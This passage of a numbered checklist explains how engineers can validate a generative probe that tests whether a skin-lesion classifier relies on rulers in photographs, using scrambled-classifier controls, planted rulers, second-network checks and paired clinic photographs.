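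2. Rebuild real photographs that contain rulers. If the rulers disappear, or the score changes much more than it does for photographs without them, the inference stops. The generator's rulers are not the rulers the classifier sees in the clinic.
3. Repeat the guided run with a scrambled classifier. If the pictures look the same as before, the trained classifier wasn't steering them. If rulers are much rarer than 1% in a large batch, the sampler is removing them. Either result makes the original 200 pictures useless as evidence, and rejection sampling at γ = 1 would be a sensible replacement.
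4. Run the probe on copies with planted rulers and on clean copies. If it misses rulers that add 3 to the log-odds, the inference stops even though the generator passed the first two checks. The fault is then probably in the search. The engineers could start from other photographs, lower the guidance strength, or use a method that forces its edits to differ.
5. If the pictures are counterfactual edits, test them on a second network. Suppose only 30 of 200 edits flip both networks. The engineers should treat the batch as 30 edits, and planted tests should count only edits that pass the same check.
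6. Test rulers directly on paired photographs from the clinic. If the score changes, the classifier uses rulers and the probe has missed them, whatever the earlier steps suggested. If it doesn't change by more than the engineers care about, they have good evidence that the classifier ignores these rulers in photographs like these.
7. List the unusual photographs that might still arrive, such as pictures from a new camera or close-ups in which the ruler fills half of the frame, and take some. The earlier steps don't cover such pictures. If the engineers can't produce an example, they should leave that kind of picture out of their claim.
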